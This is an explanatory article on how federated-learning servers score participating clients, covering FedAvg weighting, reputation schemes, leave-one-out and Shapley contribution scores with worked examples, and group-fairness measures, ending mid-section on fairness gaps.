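# Scoring participants in federated learning on performance, fairness, reliability and resilience

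## What is being scored when a federated system rates its participants?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on records that stay in the hospital, bank or phone that holds them. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which merges the copies into a single global model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm. Google uses the method for its Gboard phone keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) describes a problem the method addresses in medicine, where cost, privacy and regulation can keep patients' records in separate health systems even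 when a disease has plenty of patients overall.

The server in a federated system receives parameters from clients whose data it cannot inspect, and some of those clients may be careless or hostile. Many researchers therefore propose that the server give each client a score. Their proposals differ greatly in what the score describes and in the terms they use for it.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues divide into five steps. The server first selects some clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends them the current global model. Each client trains the model on its own data and uploads an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the global model, and starts the next round. A typical application on mobile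 devices needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

The usual averaging rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s parameters after local training in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total across all participating clients. Since every client starts the round from the same model, averaging their final parameters is equivalent to averaging their changes to that model.

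In an example with three hospitals of 600, 300 and 100 patients, one model parameter starts the round at 0.50. Local training moves it to 0.60 at the first hospital, 0.40 at the second and 0.90 at the third. The server weights each value by the hospital's share of patients and computes 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57. The smallest hospital sent the largest change, +0.40, but its weight of one tenth reduced that to 0.04.

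It is not obvious that averaging should work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the server broadcasts the same parameters to participants at the start of every round.

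FedAvg already contains a crude score, the fraction $n_k/n$, which weights participants only by how much data they have. A hospital with 600 carelessly labelled records outweighs one with 100 carefully labelled records, and the server cannot detect the difference in label quality from the record counts.

### Why updates differ

Even if the server notices that the third hospital's update looks odd, it may not be able to conclude anything from this, because client datasets are usually non-IID, meaning that they come from different distributions, and so honest updates differ. A phone's data reflect one person's habits, for example, and a hospital's reflect its patients. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) separates two common forms. Under label skew, the proportions of labels differ between clients, as when hospitals specialise in different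 diseases, but a given disease looks the same everywhere. Under domain skew, the proportions match but the same label looks different from place to place, as it might when hospitals use scanners of different makes. In both cases, local training pulls the model in several directions even though no client is at fault.

The odd update could also come from a poisoning attack, the deliberate corruption of a client's data or of the update itself. Huang and colleagues sort these attacks by aim. Byzantine attacks are meant to degrade the whole model, while backdoor attacks are meant to make it err on cases the attacker has chosen and leave its ordinary accuracy high. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, a survey by Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), describes an attack with a third aim, which is to worsen the model's treatment of one demographic group while preserving its overall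 usefulness. A server that monitors only accuracy will tend to miss the backdoor and the attack on a group.

A client may also be broken. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that stop responding or send corrupted updates among the practical problems they set aside. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025), which presents a reputation system, adds intermittent connections and overloaded machines to the list. It warns that a fixed filter can permanently exclude honest clients because of a temporary network fault or unusual data.

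How much the server can learn about a client depends on the setting. Avent and colleagues distinguish between cross-silo federations, made up of institutions, and cross-device federations, made up of devices. Cross-silo federations typically have 2 to 100 members, each with a known identity and able to take part round after round. Cross-device federations can have up to ten billion devices, without client identifiers. Each device will probably contribute to a given task only once, and 5% or more of those in a round fail or drop out. A server can still examine a phone's update, but it has no record of the phone's past behavior on which to base a reputation. Schemes that track behavior over many rounds therefore suit hospitals and banks much better than phones.

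### An update, an effect and a record of conduct

Some scores describe a single update in a single round. *GuardFed* (2025) gives each update a trust score based on how well it aligns with a reference model on the server and how unequally the client's model treats demographic groups on a synthetic dataset. The score drops very little for small lapses in fairness but sharply for severe ones.

A contribution score measures a client's effect on the global model. The simplest is the leave-one-out score, the change in some measured property when one client is removed from the full group. The more elaborate Shapley value averages a client's marginal effect over all orders in which the clients could join. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used registry data from a federation of two clients, Denmark and Norway, to predict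 death within a year of surgery for colorectal cancer. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. The joint model scored 0.805 on Danish test patients and 0.791 on Norwegian ones. Without Norway, the model trained only in Denmark scored 0.806 and 0.791. Without Denmark, the model trained only in Norway scored 0.784 and 0.802.

Subtraction gives the leave-one-out scores. Norway's score is −0.001 on Danish patients and zero on Norwegian ones. Denmark's is +0.021 on Danish patients and −0.011 on Norwegian ones. The confidence intervals overlap, so these figures are too uncertain to base payments on, but they show that a contribution can change sign with the choice of test patients.

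Reputation is a trust score that accumulates over many rounds. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every client starts with a reputation of 1. When the model's error exceeds a set multiple of its previous value, the server multiplies the reputation of every client in that round by a penalty rate below 1. With a rate of 0.8, an honest client caught in one bad round drops to 0.8 and recovers through later successful rounds, while an attacker present in five bad rounds and no good ones falls to 0.33. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) bases trust on agreement with a robust consensus of the clients instead of on performance. It gives past behaviour a coefficient of 0.95; in a plain running average with that coefficient, one round scored 0 lowers a reputation of 1 only to 0.95.

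A single hospital can score differently on each of these objects. Suppose the smallest of the three hospitals above specialises in a rare cancer that no other hospital sees. In round 30 a technician mislabels a batch of scans, so that round's update would make the model worse and gets a low score. But without this hospital the final model's accuracy would fall from 0.90 to 0.87, which gives the hospital a leave-one-out score of +0.03, perhaps the highest in the group. Its conduct is middling, since a poor connection has made it miss 12 rounds out of 50. The server would be right to discard the update, value the hospital and plan for its absences. Conversely, a punctual hospital can send faultless updates for a year and still have a leave-one-out score near zero because its records closely resemble a larger neighbour's.

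### Four criteria and their many names

The examples so far mostly use accuracy as the measured property. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, objects that contribution scores almost always do, and proposes four criteria instead:

- Performance is the share of test cases that the model gets right.
- Group fairness is similar treatment of groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex. Pejo measures it by the parity gap, the absolute difference between two groups' rates of receiving a given prediction.
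- Reliability is steadiness under random noise: does the prediction stay the same when the input is slightly blurred or corrupted?
- Resilience is resistance to deliberate attack, here to inputs that someone has altered in order to mislead the model.

A toy model in the paper classifies four of six samples correctly, for a performance score of 0.67. Its parity gap is 0.33, the overall probability that random noise changes its predictions is 0.09, and an attacker overturns one of its four correct answers. Subtracting each of these three rates from 1, so that higher is better, gives scores of 0.67, 0.91 and 0.75. Pejo's complaint applies more to contribution scores than to scoring in general, since *GuardFed* had already included group fairness when scoring updates.

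Other papers use the same words differently. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025), a scheme for paying clients, defines a client as reliable if it keeps to the agreed level of privacy noise and its speed matches the computing resources it claims to have. A hospital with excellent data would therefore be unreliable if it exaggerated its hardware. *FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) classifies even the number of clients under robustness.

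| Word | Source | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Pejo | The model's predictions hold steady under random noise |
| Reliability | Younesi and colleagues | The client behaves dependably over time |
| Reliability | Madabushi and colleagues | The client keeps to its privacy budget and reports its resources truthfully |
| Reliability (of the system) | Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues | Hardware and software run without errors, timeouts or dropouts |
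| Resilience | Pejo | The trained model withstands altered inputs |
| Resilience | Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues | Training withstands poisoned data and updates |
| Robustness | Pejo | An umbrella term for reliability and resilience |
| Robustness | Huang and colleagues | The federation withstands malicious clients |
| Robustness | Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues | Attacks, system faults, accuracy, and the reliability of clients and data |

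In practice, the danger is assuming that a result from one row applies to another. A client whose data help the model tolerate blurred scans may be offline half the time, and a rule that filters out poisoned updates may not protect the finished model against a doctored image.

"Fairness" has several meanings in federated learning. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 121 papers and sorts them into four families: group fairness, similar accuracy across clients, reward in proportion to contribution, and an equal chance to take part. Mukhtiar and colleagues list seven notions of fairness, including one that concerns how long clients wait to be paid.

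An example with two hospitals shows how the main notions of fairness differ. If the model is 85% accurate at both, it is perfectly fair in the sense of equal accuracy. Suppose it also flags 40% of men and 20% of women for follow-up at each hospital. The parity gap between men and women is then 0.20, despite the equal accuracy across hospitals. If the hospitals split a payment evenly although one supplied most of the useful data, the reward is unfair regardless of how the model treats patients.

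Some of these aims conflict. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that some researchers think it unfair for a client with poor data to get as accurate a model as a client with good data, which is what equal accuracy requires. Equal accuracy and fair payment usually protect the client, which may be an entire hospital, whereas group fairness protects the patients inside it. Taik and colleagues criticise the field for blurring protection of the system with protection of its users. They also found that fewer than 10% of the papers tested their fairness methods on data from the relevant domain, so a paper that uses hospitals as its motivating example may report results on handwritten digits.

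### What the scores are for

The mildest use of a reputation score is to weight a client's contribution. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) multiplies each client's data count by its reputation $r_k$, so the FedAvg weight becomes $n_k r_k / \sum_j n_j r_j$. If the third hospital in the numerical example has a reputation of 0.5 and the other two have a reputation of 1, the new parameter value is 0.553 instead of 0.57. Reputation also makes up 30% of the score the system uses to select which clients train in a round. The rest depends on hardware, current load and network delay.

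A harsher use of scores is to exclude clients. Younesi and colleagues classify clients as trusted, suspicious or untrusted, and the server fully includes trusted clients, partly includes suspicious ones and excludes untrusted ones. To set payments, Madabushi and colleagues use a weighted sum of a client's contribution, speed and reliability. Scores can also be used to audit what a client has already done. In *Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Tariq, Serhani and colleagues (2023) ask whether there is hostile intent behind a client's model and whether the client trained it on its own data. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) seeks scores that let institutions divide rewards and detect misbehaviour even when encryption hides individual updates from the server.

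An error in the score does more harm in some of these uses than in others. A mistaken weight affects one round and can be corrected in the next, but a client that the server has excluded may get no chance to recover. Selecting clients requires only a ranking, while paying them requires the actual sizes of the scores to be right, which is much harder to achieve when the scores are noisy.

### Scoring the federation as a whole

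Some work rates the entire system rather than individual clients. An early example is FederatedTrust, a tool that Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues built in 2023. It groups its metrics under six pillars: privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability, accountability and federation (how the system manages its clients and combines their models). The tool converts each metric to a scale from 0 to 1, averages the metrics within each pillar in stages, and then averages the pillars into one trust score.

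In one comparison, nine clients, one per internet-connected device, trained a model to detect malicious network traffic. The second configuration added privacy noise, replaced the mean with a median, selected more clients per round, balanced the classes and used a larger network. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.98, and the trust score rose from 0.57 to 0.68. Most of the gain came from the privacy pillar, which rose from 0.31 to 0.71 and so added about 0.07 to the trust score, the average of six pillars. The score is useful to an engineer choosing a configuration, but it doesn't show which of the nine devices deserves trust.

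The fairness pillar also rose, from 0.49 to 0.70, because participation was more even and the classes were better balanced. The tool did not measure any demographic group. A follow-up, *Assessing the Sustainability and Trustworthiness of Federated Learning Models* (2023), added a seventh pillar for sustainability, with metrics such as computing performance per watt, but still scored the federation as a whole.

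Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues included client reputation, data quality and a group-fairness index in their taxonomy but left all three out of the working prototype. They saw no clear way to measure reputation in a simulation. Judging data quality would have meant testing every client's update in every round, which would have taken a lot of computation. The group-fairness index required sensitive attributes that they did not know how to use without leaking them.

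## How is one client's effect on the shared model measured?

To measure a client's effect on the shared model, the server has to compare a model that includes the client's work with one that leaves it out. Many such comparisons are possible, because a client's effect depends on who else is taking part. A contribution score therefore needs something close to the round-by-round testing that Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues found too resource-intensive.

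Most contribution scores start from a value function $v(S)$, which assigns a number to every possible group of clients $S$, called a coalition in game theory. The number is usually the test accuracy of a model built from that coalition alone, or that model's gain over an earlier one.

Suppose that a federation has three clients, A, B and C, and that the previous global model classifies 70% of the server's test cases correctly. The server tries every combination of the three clients' updates and gets these results:

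| Clients included | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 |
| A | 77 | 7 |
| B | 74 | 4 |
| C | 73 | 3 |
| A and B | 79 | 9 |
| A and C | 78 | 8 |
| B and C | 77 | 7 |
| A, B and C | 80 | 10 |

The three clients' separate gains add up to 14 points, but together they gain only 10, so some of what they contribute to the model must overlap. The scoring methods differ mainly in how they divide this overlap among the clients.

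### Removing one client

With $N$ for the full group and $i$ for the client removed, the leave-one-out score is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Without A the gain is 7 instead of 10, so A scores 3. B scores 10 − 8 = 2, and C scores 10 − 9 = 1. This takes little compute, since a federation of $n$ clients needs only $n + 1$ models.

The three scores add up to 6, so 4 of the 10 points are credited to nobody. Leave-one-out gives a client no credit for anything the others could have supplied. In the extreme case, two hospitals hold identical records, and the model gains the same 6 points whether it trains on one hospital's records or both. Each hospital then scores zero, and a server that dropped every client with a score of zero would drop both and lose all 6 points.

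### Averaging over every order of joining

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, accounts for overlap between clients' contributions by adding clients one at a time and crediting each with the resulting gain in the shared model's performance. Because clients that join earlier have an advantage, the method averages each client's credit over every possible order.

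| Order of joining | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The Shapley values are therefore 5, 3 and 2, which add up to the full 10 points. Many of the orders repeat the same comparison (A joins an empty group in two of the six), so a shorter route to the same result is to average the gains for each size of coalition first:

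$$\phi_i = \frac{g_i(0) + g_i(1) + \dots + g_i(n-1)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients, and $g_i(k)$ is the average of $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ over every coalition $S$ of $k$ other clients. Each coalition size therefore has the same total weight. A adds 7 on its own, 5 on average when it joins B or C alone, and 3 when it joins both. The mean of these three values is 5, as in the table.

Leave-one-out applies the same idea but puts all the weight on the largest coalition. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) treats both methods as semivalues, a family whose members differ only in how much weight they give to coalitions of each size.

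The two scores rank the participants the same way in the A, B, C example, but they can differ. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the Shapley value with three people working on a project worth 100 points. The first two are each worth 50 alone and 60 as a pair. The third is worth only 10 alone but forms a pair worth 90 with either of the others. The Shapley values are 35, 35 and 30, which put the third person last, while the leave-one-out scores are 10, 10 and 40, which put the third person first. The choice of formula can therefore decide whether a specialist who adds little alone but a lot to a team is ranked as the most or the least valuable member.

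### The four axioms

Researchers favour the Shapley value because it is the only scoring rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, at once. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2021) explains what they mean for a federation:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full group. In the example, 5 + 3 + 2 = 10.
- Symmetry: two clients that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score. The two hospitals with identical records would get 3 points each.
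- Null player: a client that makes no difference to any coalition scores zero.
- Additivity: if the value function is a sum of two parts, such as results on two test sets, a client's score is the sum of its scores on the parts.

Leave-one-out satisfies all of these except efficiency, which matters more for some uses than others. Fan and colleagues don't require efficiency because they care only about clients' relative contributions. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) argues similarly about valuing individual data points, on the grounds that accuracy is not measured in money and that finding bad data requires only a ranking. A consortium dividing a fixed budget has more reason to want efficiency, although it could also rescale any set of positive scores to add up to the budget.

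Diehl and Wilson point out that the axioms constrain how a federation divides a given value function among its clients but provide little basis for judging whether that function was a fair choice.

### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

A federation of $n$ clients has $2^n$ coalitions, counting the empty one. Three clients have 8, ten have 1,024 and twenty have 1,048,576. Under the original definition, the server would need a separately trained model for each coalition. If one training run took an hour, a twenty-client federation would need about 120 years of computing to score its members once. The clients would have to do most of that work, since only they can train on their data.

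Monte Carlo estimation reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate by sampling some of the possible orders and averaging over them. It does not reduce the work of training each model, which is the larger obstacle in federated learning.

### Recombining updates instead of retraining

The server already holds the clients' updates from every round, so it can build a model for any coalition by averaging only that coalition's updates and adding the result to the current global model. Liu and colleagues write this as

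$$M_S = M + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{|D_i|}{|D_S|}\, \Delta_i$$

where $M$ is the global model at the start of the round, $\Delta_i$ is client $i$'s update, $|D_i|$ is the size of its dataset and $|D_S|$ is the total for the coalition. The table of gains for A, B and C could come from a single round in this way. To get the figure for A and B, the server leaves C's update out of the average and tests the resulting model. No client has to train again. The server computes Shapley values for the round, does the same in the next round, and adds up each client's scores at the end.

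This method still has to test $2^n$ coalitions in each round. When Liu and colleagues profiled it with ten clients and a dataset of handwritten digits, testing the recombined models took about 98.5% of the running time.

The shortcut also changes what the score means. If C had never joined, A and B would have received different global models from the second round onwards and would have sent back different updates. Recombination removes C only from the current round's average and keeps the updates that A and B sent in the run that included C. Fan and colleagues note that the round-by-round score equals the classical Shapley value when there is only one round and every client takes part. In any longer run, it measures how useful a client's updates were in the training that took place, which may differ from the effect of leaving the client out from the start.

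Another problem is that when the server selects only some clients in each round, the others get zero for that round. Suppose two clients have identical data and each earns 0.1 points whenever the server selects it. If the server happens to select one 30 times and the other 20 times, they finish with 3 points and 2 points, which violates symmetry. Fan and colleagues propose to estimate the missing values. They use a table with a row for every round and a column for every coalition, in which the server can fill in only the entries for coalitions of clients it selected in that round. Clients' contributions change gradually between rounds, so a few underlying patterns should explain most of the table, and standard methods for completing such tables can fill the gaps. They prove that the table has this simple structure if the models' loss functions are sufficiently smooth, and that symmetry and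 the null-player condition approximately hold again if the completion is accurate.

### Three savings in GTG-Shapley

Liu and colleagues' method, Guided Truncation Gradient Shapley (GTG-Shapley), still recombines updates but tests fewer models. Later work often uses it as a reference point, and Pejo uses it for all four criteria.

The server first tests the global model before and after each round. If the difference is below a set threshold, the server gives every client a score of zero for that round and runs no further tests. Most of the improvement usually comes early in training, so the server can skip further testing in many of the later rounds.

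It also stops partway through an order. Once the clients already in the group achieve nearly the whole gain of the full group, the remaining clients get zero for that order. With a threshold of 1.5 points in the example, the server would stop after A and B, whose 9 points are 1 point short of the total. C would then get 0 instead of 1 in the two orders where it joins last, and its score would fall from 2 to 1.67. Stopping early saves little with three clients, but with ten clients it removes seven tests from an order that reaches the threshold after the third client.

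The rest of the reduction in computation comes from choosing the sampled orders carefully. A small random sample may place one client late every time. If the server drew only the orders A, B, C and B, A, C, it would estimate C's value at 1 instead of 2. GTG-Shapley rotates the clients through the first few positions and fills the rest of the order at random. In the example, the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B put each client first once. They give estimates of 5, 2.67 and 2.33, which are close to the true values, using only three of the six possible orders.

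The researchers tested GTG-Shapley with ten clients on the handwritten digits, where they could also compute exact Shapley values by retraining. They used five settings, in which clients had identical data distributions, different mixes of digits, different dataset sizes, wrong labels or noisy images. When all clients had similar data, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times as fast as the best competing method. Its estimates were within 0.01 of the exact values on each of three distance measures in every setting except the one with different mixes of digits. This exception is serious because such label skew is normal among hospitals and phones.

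### Scoring an update by its direction

Adaptive weighting (ADP) compares each client's update with the combined update instead of testing coalitions. It treats each update as an arrow in a space with one dimension per model parameter, and measures the angle between the two arrows. *Fast-Convergent Federated Learning with Adaptive Weighting* (2020) introduced the method to speed up training on non-IID data by giving more weight to clients whose updates point the same way as the combined update. On handwritten digits, it needed up to 54.1% fewer rounds than FedAvg.

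*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a contribution score, with the formula

$$\theta_k^{t+1} = \frac{t\,\theta_k^t + 1 - \cos \alpha_k^t}{t+1}, \qquad \mathrm{ADP}_k = \frac{1 - e^{-1/\theta_k}}{1 + e^{-1/\theta_k}}$$

where $\alpha_k^t$ is the angle between client $k$'s update and the aggregate in round $t$, and $\theta_k$ is the running average of one minus its cosine. A client whose updates always match the aggregate has $\theta_k$ close to 0 and a score close to 1. At a steady 60 degrees the score is 0.76, and at a right angle it is 0.46. Even a client that always points in the opposite direction keeps a score of 0.24, so ADP lowers a client's standing without ever reducing it to nothing.

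ADP needs one comparison per client and no test data, but it measures agreement with the group, which is different from improving the model. If two hospitals hold identical records, both their updates may point in nearly the same direction as the aggregate and score highly, even though the model would lose nothing if one of them left. A hospital with unusual patients may send an update at nearly a right angle to the others because its data contain something new. Liu and colleagues objected to similarity-based scores because, on non-IID data, the most useful partner is often the one whose data differ from the rest.

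Pejo and colleagues compared ADP and GTG-Shapley on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the data very unequally among five clients and rescaled each method's scores to add up to 1. The client with 51.1% of the images received an ADP score of 0.556, and the client with 6.1% received 0.054. Their GTG-Shapley scores were 0.187 and 0.198, and all five GTG-Shapley scores were between 0.187 and 0.219. The researchers concluded that ADP mainly measures how much data a client has, whereas GTG-Shapley measures the quality of that data. The link between ADP score and data share is partly built in, because a client with half the data supplies about half of the aggregate and is bound to resemble it.

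Their test with mislabelled images casts some doubt on the other half of that conclusion. The researchers gave five clients similar data, then randomly reassigned none of the first client's labels, a quarter of the second's, and so on up to all of the fifth's. ADP ranked the clients in the correct order, from 0.215 for the clean one to 0.173 for the one with random labels. GTG-Shapley gave its highest score, 0.218, to the client with three quarters of its labels reassigned, compared with 0.203 for the clean client and 0.189 for the fully random one. Its scores varied between repetitions by more than most of these differences. ADP probably did well because the clean clients had similar data and so agreed with one another, which made a client with bad labels stand out. It would lose that advantage in a federation where honest clients disagree.

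### Choosing the test set

Every score that relies on a value function depends on how that function is defined, most obviously on the choice of test set. In the registry data from Denmark and Norway, each country's leave-one-out score depended on which country's patients the researchers used to test the model.

Additivity makes this effect easy to calculate when value is measured by accuracy. Suppose a quarter of the test cases are from patients with a rare disease, and client C has a Shapley value of 5 points of accuracy on those cases and 1 point on the rest. Its overall Shapley value is ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2, as in the example. If half the test cases were rare, C's value would be 3, with the same client and the same model. Whoever assembles the test set therefore decides how much each kind of knowledge counts toward a client's value.

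### Choosing the baseline

The Shapley value also depends on the value of the empty coalition, because every client joins first in some of the orders. In the example, the baseline was the previous global model, with 70% accuracy. If the server instead used an untrained model with 10% accuracy, every coalition's gain would rise by 60 points, and the three clients would split this increase equally, at 20 points each. Their Shapley values would be 25, 23 and 22. A's share of the total would fall from 50% to about 36%, and C's would rise from 20% to about 31%. The leave-one-out scores would stay at 3, 2 and 1, since they don't use the empty coalition.

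This is a practical problem in the first round of training, when the previous model is untrained. Pejo ran ten rounds and left the first out of the scores because its large jump in accuracy would have outweighed the other nine.

A very small coalition may have too few records to fit the model. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a regression with 100 variables, which has no unique solution for a coalition with fewer than 100 records. An analyst might defensibly switch to a simpler model for such coalitions or treat them as worth no more than the baseline. If a server decided that one client alone was too little to train on, and set the gains of A, B and C alone to zero, their Shapley values would change from 5, 3 and 2 to 3.83, 3.33 and 2.83. A's lead over C would shrink from 3 points to 1, although the final model would be the same. Recombining updates avoids the missing solutions, because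 every client has already sent something to test, but it doesn't settle whether it is sensible to score a model built from one small client's update.

### Choosing accuracy or loss

Accuracy changes only when a prediction changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Loss, the quantity that training minimises, also depends on the model's confidence. If an update raises the model's probability for a correct diagnosis from 0.55 to 0.95, accuracy stays the same, but the usual logarithmic loss for that patient falls from 0.60 to 0.05. A client that mainly improves confidence can therefore score near zero on accuracy and well on loss. The reverse can happen if a client corrects several borderline cases but makes the model confidently wrong about another. Loss is more sensitive to small contributions, but a few extreme errors can dominate it.

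Even two measures based on the same right and wrong answers can produce different rankings. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compared Shapley values based on accuracy with values based on the F1 score, which balances a model's missed cases against its false alarms. The paper ranked data points rather than clients, and measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. On a breast-cancer dataset the correlation was 0.95, so the choice of measure hardly mattered. On a credit dataset it was −0.47, so the two measures put most pairs in opposite orders.

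The Banzhaf value, a semivalue that gives every coalition equal weight regardless of its size, was steadier on most of the eight datasets, with a correlation of 0.87 on the credit data, but worse than the Shapley value on one. These figures are for individual data points and do not apply directly to clients such as hospitals or banks, which hold many points, because pooling the points may cancel out some of these reversals. A federation can check for reversals among its own clients with little extra computation, because once it has built a coalition's model, it can compute accuracy, F1 and loss from the same predictions.

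### Why scores shrink as clients multiply

Shapley values sum to the model's total gain (the efficiency property), so for a given gain, the average score falls as the federation grows. If the model gains 10 points in total, three clients average 3.3 points each and a hundred clients average 0.1. Leave-one-out scores tend to fall even faster, because each client has a smaller weight in the averaged model and another client is more likely to have similar data.

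As a federation grows, clients' scores eventually become too small to measure. With 500 test cases, each case accounts for 0.2 points of accuracy, so a client with a true value of 0.1 points accounts for only half a case. Pejo and colleagues limited their experiments to five clients because most scores converge to zero in larger groups, and Pejo used 4 and 20 clients for a similar reason. Both note that they model federations of institutions, which are often small. A larger test set helps, as does using loss instead of accuracy, but neither makes it easy to tell the 40th most valuable of a hundred clients from the 60th.

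### Trajectory Shapley

Two methods from 2026 try to make Shapley-type scores practical for federations of a hundred clients or more. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (Kuznetsov and Wang, 2026) changes the value function. In each round the server trains a copy of the global model on its own validation data, and the resulting update serves as a reference. A coalition's value depends on how close its average update comes to that reference:

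$$v(S) = \left(1 + \frac{\lVert \Delta_S - \Delta_{\text{val}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{val}} \rVert^2}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\Delta_S$ is the coalition's average update and $\Delta_{\text{val}}$ is the reference. A perfect match has a value of 1, and the empty coalition, which changes nothing, has a value of 0.5. An update of the same length as the reference but at a right angle to it has a value of 0.33, which is worse than sending nothing. The server estimates Shapley values from a sample of client orderings and adds them up over the rounds. It then sets negative totals to zero and uses the totals as weights for averaging updates.

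Kuznetsov and Wang tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of whom 20 or 50 had systematically wrong labels. The server selected 10 clients per round for 500 rounds, sampled 20 orders each time and held 500 validation images. The method achieved higher final accuracy and lower loss than FedAvg, leave-one-out weighting and an earlier Shapley method based on the angle between updates. With 20 malicious clients, it gave all of them zero weight. It also gave zero weight to many honest clients with non-IID data, presumably because their updates differed too much from the server's reference.

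Sampling 20 orders limits the computation, and the clients do no additional training, but the server has to do an extra training run in every round. The experiment shows that the weights produce a better model when many labels are wrong. The researchers did not compute exact Shapley values, so the experiment doesn't show how closely the weights match them. Because the value function is no longer accuracy or loss, a score of 0.02 can't be converted into points of performance.

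### Hierarchical gradient-based Shapley

*Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) keeps a conventional value function, the reduction in loss on the server's validation data, but reduces the number of players. The server compresses each update to about a thousand numbers that roughly preserve the distances between updates. It then groups clients with similar updates, forming about $\sqrt{n}$ clusters for $n$ clients, so 100 hospitals become 10 clusters. It estimates a Shapley value for each cluster from 50 sampled orders. Finally, it divides each cluster's value among its members according to how well their updates align with the direction that would reduce the validation loss, giving nothing to clients whose updates point away from that direction.

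The researchers compared the resulting rankings with reference Shapley values. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Method | Rank correlation, 16 clients (CIFAR-10) | Time | Rank correlation, 100 clients (chest X-rays) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1.000 | 18,500 s | – | – |
| 10,000 sampled orders | – | – | 0.990 | 19,200 s |
| Similarity of direction | 0.355 | 0.55 s | – | – |
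| GTG-Shapley | 0.810 | 12.4 s | 0.782 | 310.5 s |
| Hierarchical method | 0.985 | 0.5 s | 0.965 | 14.2 s |

With 1,000 clients and a text-prediction task, the hierarchical method took 25.5 seconds and had a correlation of 0.941, while sampling 10,000 orders took 24,000 seconds. The low score for directional similarity supports the objection to angle-based scores, although the researchers used a simpler version than ADP. GTG-Shapley's 0.81 is also worse than the tests in its own paper suggested.

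Only the 16-client comparison uses exact values. An exact calculation for 100 clients would require evaluating about $10^{30}$ coalitions, so the larger tests compare against a sampled estimate.

The speedup means that two of the axioms, efficiency and symmetry, hold only approximately, with an error that grows as the clients within a cluster become less alike. The null-player condition still holds exactly. Within a cluster, a formula that rewards alignment exponentially replaces the Shapley calculation. With the paper's settings, a client whose alignment score is 0.25 higher than a neighbour's receives a share about 148 times as large. The average error in the size of the scores was nonetheless small in the 16-client test, at 0.012 compared with 0.115 for GTG-Shapley. A consortium paying its members would still want to know how the method treats two similar hospitals in the same cluster,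 because an average over all clients could hide a very unequal split between them.

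## How can a client be scored on group fairness?

The server can calculate a client's contribution score using group fairness instead of accuracy as the value function, with the same leave-one-out or Shapley method. Most schemes that weight clients by fairness use less computation by having each client measure fairness on its own data and send the server a single local fairness score. The two kinds of score measure different things, so a client can score very well on one and appear harmful on the other.

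### The parity gap and the equal-opportunity gap

Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no prediction $\hat{Y}$, such as whether to flag a patient for follow-up. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, with 1 for yes, and let $A$ be 0 or 1 depending on the patient's group. The parity gap compares how often the model flags each group:

$$\text{parity gap} = |r_0 - r_1|, \qquad r_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$$

Here $r_a$ is the share of group $a$ that the model flags.

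The equal-opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people for whom yes is the correct answer:

$$\text{equal-opportunity gap} = |t_0 - t_1|, \qquad t_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\ Y=1)$$

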